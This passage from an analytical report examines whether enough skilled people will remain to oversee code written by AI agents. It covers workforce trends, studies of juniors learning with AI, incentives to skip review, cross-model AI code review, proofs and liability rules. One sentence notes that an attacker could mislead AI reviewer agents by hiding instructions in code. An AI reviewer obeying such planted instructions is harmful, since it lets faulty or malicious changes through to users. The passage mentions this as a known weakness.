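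Organisations that have paid staff and control their own code seem to keep up better. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 629 open-source patches, because an internal "issue" may be much easier to fix than a flaw in a program that millions of people use. But Anthropic can assign engineers and its strongest models to its backlog, whereas an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers. In January 2027, the company plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws, which is short for a small project that already has a queue of reports.

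## What a larger, smaller or more senior workforce would mean for oversight

Employment forecasts are only a rough guide to the number of reviewers, because a headcount includes people who can't yet judge a complicated change. The number of reviewers is also only one part of oversight capacity, and whether that capacity is enough depends on how much code there is as well.

### If the workforce grows

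A growing workforce can still fall behind if the amount of code grows faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of developers will grow by about 1 percent a year. At that rate, the number would take 26 years to rise by 30 percent, which is how much adopting agents increased the lines of code added at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study. Faster hiring might not be enough either. If a company's staff grew by 5 percent a year and its code by 20 percent, each developer would be responsible for almost twice as much code after five years.

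Some of that code needs little checking, such as a script that an accountant runs once and deletes. In *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, Laycock (2026) expects people outside the profession to build much more software, while experienced engineers design the platforms and safeguards that let them do it safely. An engineer who sets up one company-wide control on customer data could protect hundreds of small programs without reading any of them. Oversight capacity would then grow faster than headcount. But Laycock is chief technology officer of Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells such expertise, and the essay gives no figures.

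The clearer advantage of growth comes later. A company that keeps hiring beginners will have more people able to review code in ten years.

### If it shrinks

Suppose a company has eight systems and twelve developers, and each developer knows two systems well, so that three people know each system. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that a particular system loses all three is 1 in 1,000. With eight developers, two people know each system, and the chance of losing both is 1 in 100. With four, one person knows each system, and the chance of losing that person is 1 in 10. The true risk is probably higher, because people often leave together.

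When developers leave, a company loses some of their knowledge even though it keeps their code. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working beside an expert and can't fully write down. An agent can explain that the online shop's checkout rounds discounts down, but it may not be able to find out why if the only person who knew has left. If the company hires again, the new developers can't learn from colleagues who are gone.

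How much a loss of oversight capacity matters depends on why a company's workforce shrank. If coding agents had become as dependable as compilers, the company would need less oversight and could safely lose some of that capacity. If managers had cut staff because they expected such agents to arrive soon, the company would have lost the capacity while it still needed it.

### If it becomes more senior

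A workforce with more experienced people and fewer beginners is good at reviewing code today, but it may have too few beginners to replace those experienced people later.

Take a group of 100 experienced engineers. Each year 5 percent leave and five juniors are promoted, so the number stays at 100. If promotions fall to three a year, the number after t years is

60 + 40 × 0.95^t

The workforce tends towards 60 engineers, because at that size the 5 percent who leave amount to three people, the same number as arrive. The table also shows how much code each engineer would have to oversee compared with the start.

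| Years | Experienced engineers | Code per engineer, total code constant | Code per engineer, total code growing 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 91 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 84 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 74 | 1.3 | 9.0 |

Growth in code matters more here than the loss of engineers. If the group had stayed at 100 engineers, each would still have 2.6 times as much code after ten years.

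The drop from five promotions to three is 40 percent, which matches Raymond and Dillon's rough estimate of how much adopting Copilot reduces hiring of junior software engineers. Promotions would fall by the same percentage as hiring only if companies keep promoting the same share of juniors. The example also assumes that people leave at a steady rate, that newly promoted engineers are as good as earlier ones, and that nobody joins from outside.

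Several things could offset the decline. If only 3 percent of engineers left each year, three promotions a year would keep the group at 100. Companies could promote a larger share of their juniors. Tools that let each engineer check 19 percent more code would make up for the first ten years' losses, as long as the amount of code didn't grow. A single company could also hire experienced people from its rivals, but that wouldn't increase their number in the profession as a whole.

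The example is too optimistic about timing. If juniors need five years to become experienced, a cut in hiring doesn't affect the experienced group for five years, and a company could easily conclude that it had done no harm. Recovery is also slow, because getting from 84 back to 100 in five years would take almost eight promotions a year, all of people already in junior jobs.

### Who teaches the beginners, and who wants to be one

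In Ide's model, expertise can suffer even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't fall. The best experts need fewer novices once machines do the routine work, so some novices end up with weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves. Output rises at first, but growth can slow later. The effect reverses if automation saves experts so much supervision time that they can take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI better fits the case where the best experts need fewer novices, but notes that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced novices go.

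Fewer people may also want to start a career in software. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models a career in which people must do junior work before they can do senior work. In the model, automating junior work lowers junior pay and raises senior pay, so more of the career's pay comes later.

Suppose senior work accounts for 60 percent of output, so juniors earn 40 and seniors earn 60. Suppose also that interest over half a career is 50 percent, or about 2 percent a year. A whole career is then worth 40 + 60/1.5 = 80 at its start.

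| Cost of automated junior work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 percent below the old junior wage | 36 | 64 | 79 |
| 50 percent below | 20 | 95 | 83 |

If automation saves only a little, the career becomes less attractive and the supply of experienced workers falls. If it saves a lot, higher senior pay more than makes up for the poor start. (The table holds the interest rate fixed, whereas in the model it adjusts.)

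Asriyan and colleagues find in data on US robots that industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs. The workforces in those industries also became older, and their pay rose more steeply with age. Software doesn't clearly fit this pattern so far, because young developers' pay has kept up with that of older ones. The immediate obstacle for young developers seems to be getting a first job.

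### Learning to code with AI help

Even the juniors who get hired may learn less if AI does the work that used to teach them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial, supported by Anthropic, of 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution, and the other half had only web search and the instructions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

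The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the trial gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which bear most directly on oversight. The programmers without AI had run into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to work out what caused them.

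How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
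| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The trial measured about an hour of learning one library, and more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so it can't show what years of AI use do to a beginner. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because agents require even less of the user.

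In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, while the others used a restricted chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent met more of the game's requirements but understood their own code much less. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the students who had used it did only slightly better, despite starting from better code.

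Students who accepted an agent's changes file by file understood the code better than those who accepted everything automatically, but less well than the average student who had written the code. Weaker programmers with an agent submitted games as accurate as those of stronger programmers, so a manager who judges juniors by their finished work may promote people who can't review anyone else's. These results come from students on a single small project, and professionals who work on the same system for years have more reason to learn it.

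*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials in several subjects and finds that AI harmed learning in some and improved it in others. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor and then scored 17 percent lower on an exam without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no detectable loss. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised later scores without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Fan concludes that nobody knows the effect across the population, because the large datasets record what people do with AI but don't measure their skills without it.

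Companies could therefore train juniors with tools that explain and give hints, but they may struggle to make juniors use them. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

Simulated work is another option. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the flow of new expertise as

δ × E^γ × (P + σ × V)^(1 − γ)

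where E is time in education, P is practice on real work, V is simulated practice, and σ is how useful an hour of simulation is compared with an hour of real work. δ sets the overall pace, and γ is the weight of theory. With γ at 0.3, halving real practice would cut the flow of new expertise by 38 percent, close to the fall in the promotion example. If simulation were half as useful as real work, a trainee would need two hours of it for every hour lost. Nobody has measured these numbers for software, and somebody has to pay trainees for work that no customer buys.

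### Why companies might release unchecked code

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI lowers the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes experienced people's time. Companies then have a reason to skip checking if others bear part of the cost of failure.

Suppose a change to the online shop has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that would do $50,000 of damage, $10,000 of it to the shop and the rest to its customers. A review costs $200 and always finds the fault. On average the review prevents $500 of damage, so it is worth doing overall. But only $100 of that damage would fall on the shop, so the shop is better off without the review.

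Cheap code doesn't alter that calculation for a single change, but it makes reviews look expensive by comparison. If a developer's time to write the change costs $1,000, a $200 review makes up 17 percent of the total. If an agent writes it for $20, the same review makes up 91 percent, and a competitor that skips reviews can charge far less. Customers who can't tell reviewed software from unreviewed software may well buy the cheaper product.

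The argument is theoretical and dramatically worded, with a warning of a "Hollow Economy" that produces a great deal of little real use. Reputation and contracts already make companies bear much of the cost of their failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that liability law and industry regulation already largely keep people in control. The incentive is probably strongest where the damage is delayed or spread thinly, as when a leak exposes a million customers' addresses and each loses a little.

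The conclusion also depends on whether checking continues to take a lot of work. Catalini and colleagues allow for "easy verification", where checking an answer takes far less work than producing it. The more software fits this description, the less the size of the workforce matters for oversight.

### AI reviewers

The obvious way to make checking code cheaper is to have AI do it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming-contest problems and review each other's solutions. The table shows the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests.

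| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review helped the weaker author a great deal but didn't help the stronger one. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13. A company could have done slightly better by letting Claude write everything without review. This is a problem for AI review in general, because no stronger model exists to check the best one available. But the reviewers in the experiment couldn't run the code, and newer models with access to tests may do better.

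Adding reviewers helps little if they all miss the same faults. If three AI reviewers each missed 30 percent of faults, and their mistakes were independent, only 2.7 percent of faults would get past all three. But if every model missed the same fifth of all faults, about 20 percent would get past all three, and even a hundred reviewers would hardly do better.

Real models seem to be somewhere in between. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two separate reviews by that same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from the second model's ability than from its being different. Song also cites a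 comparison of many models in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will replace human inspection anyway. It accepts that a model may miss the kinds of flaws it tends to introduce, and proposes requiring several agents, possibly built on different models, to agree before a change goes through. It also concedes that an attacker could mislead the agents by hiding instructions in the code, which would not work on a human reviewer.

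False alarms limit the savings too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 90 percent of those along with 10 percent of the sound ones. People then examine 140 changes instead of all 1,000, but 95 of the 140 are sound, and five faulty changes go through. This arrangement would suit an internal dashboard better than a payment system, where one missed fault could be very expensive.

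### Tests and proofs

Automated tests run the program and compare its output with the expected result. They are easy to repeat, but they cover only the cases that someone thought of. If an agent wrongly assumes that a customer who returns half an order keeps the whole discount, it may build the same mistake into the test, and the faulty code will pass. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which AI-written tests had the same blind spots as the model that generated them. It recommends judging code against a specification written by people, and reports that in one company's live system, developers adopted 90.9 percent more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when the reviewer worked from such specifications.

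A machine-checked proof goes further by showing that a program meets its specification for every possible input. A small, trusted program checks each step and rejects a bad proof, so an accepted proof can be trusted even if an unreliable agent wrote it. People would then have to review the specification but not the code. If 1,000 lines of specification covered the 42,000 lines that the ten-person team's agents change each week, the team's reading would fall from 210 hours to five.

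A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. An agent could prove that no customer ever uses a discount code twice, while the specification doesn't cover returns at all. Specifications can also grow until they are as hard to get right as the program, as happened with the diagrams behind the CASE tools of the 1980s. Proofs therefore look most useful for requirements that are short and rarely change, such as a rule that money leaving one account must arrive in another. For a checkout page that changes every week, the difficult part is still deciding what it should do.

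### Liability and human sign-off

Governments could make companies pay for more of the damage their software causes. In the shop example, a company liable for the full $50,000 would pay for the $200 review. Catalini and colleagues suggest strict liability, compulsory insurance, or financial guarantees that grow with the scale of what a company's agents do. They add that insurers can't price the risk until companies report incidents in a standard way and keep records of what their agents did. They also say that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks.

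Liability would give companies a reason to hire people who can check code, but they would use proofs or AI reviewers instead if those reduced losses more cheaply. That would suit customers, who want the damage prevented by whatever means works.

A rule requiring a qualified person to sign off on each change would protect jobs more directly but cost more. The table shows the cost for the same ten-person team, at the median US developer's pay of about $65 an hour.

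| What someone must read | Hours a week | Cost a week | Share of the team's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 percent that handles payments or customer accounts | 31.5 | about $2,000 | 8% |
| Everything | 210 | about $13,700 | 53% |

A rule that all the code must be read would occupy more than five full-time developers. It would also make software more expensive and slower to change, which would reduce demand for it and could eliminate some of the jobs the rule created. A rule limited to the riskiest code is much easier to justify.

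The rule would also need to limit how much code one engineer may approve, or a company could have a single person sign for everything. Such a limit would set a minimum number of staff for a given amount of code. That would create demand for reviewers, but it is also why companies would resist the limit more than any other part of the rule.

Stricter rules could worsen the shortage of experienced people at first. Companies would compete for the engineers allowed to sign off, and large firms that can afford those engineers and the insurance might gain at the expense of small ones. Higher pay for those engineers would make the career more attractive, but it wouldn't give any single company a reason to train beginners whom a rival could hire away. A sign-off rule could address this by letting juniors do part of the required code reading under supervision. Each review would take longer, but the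 juniors would get some of the practice that agents have taken over.
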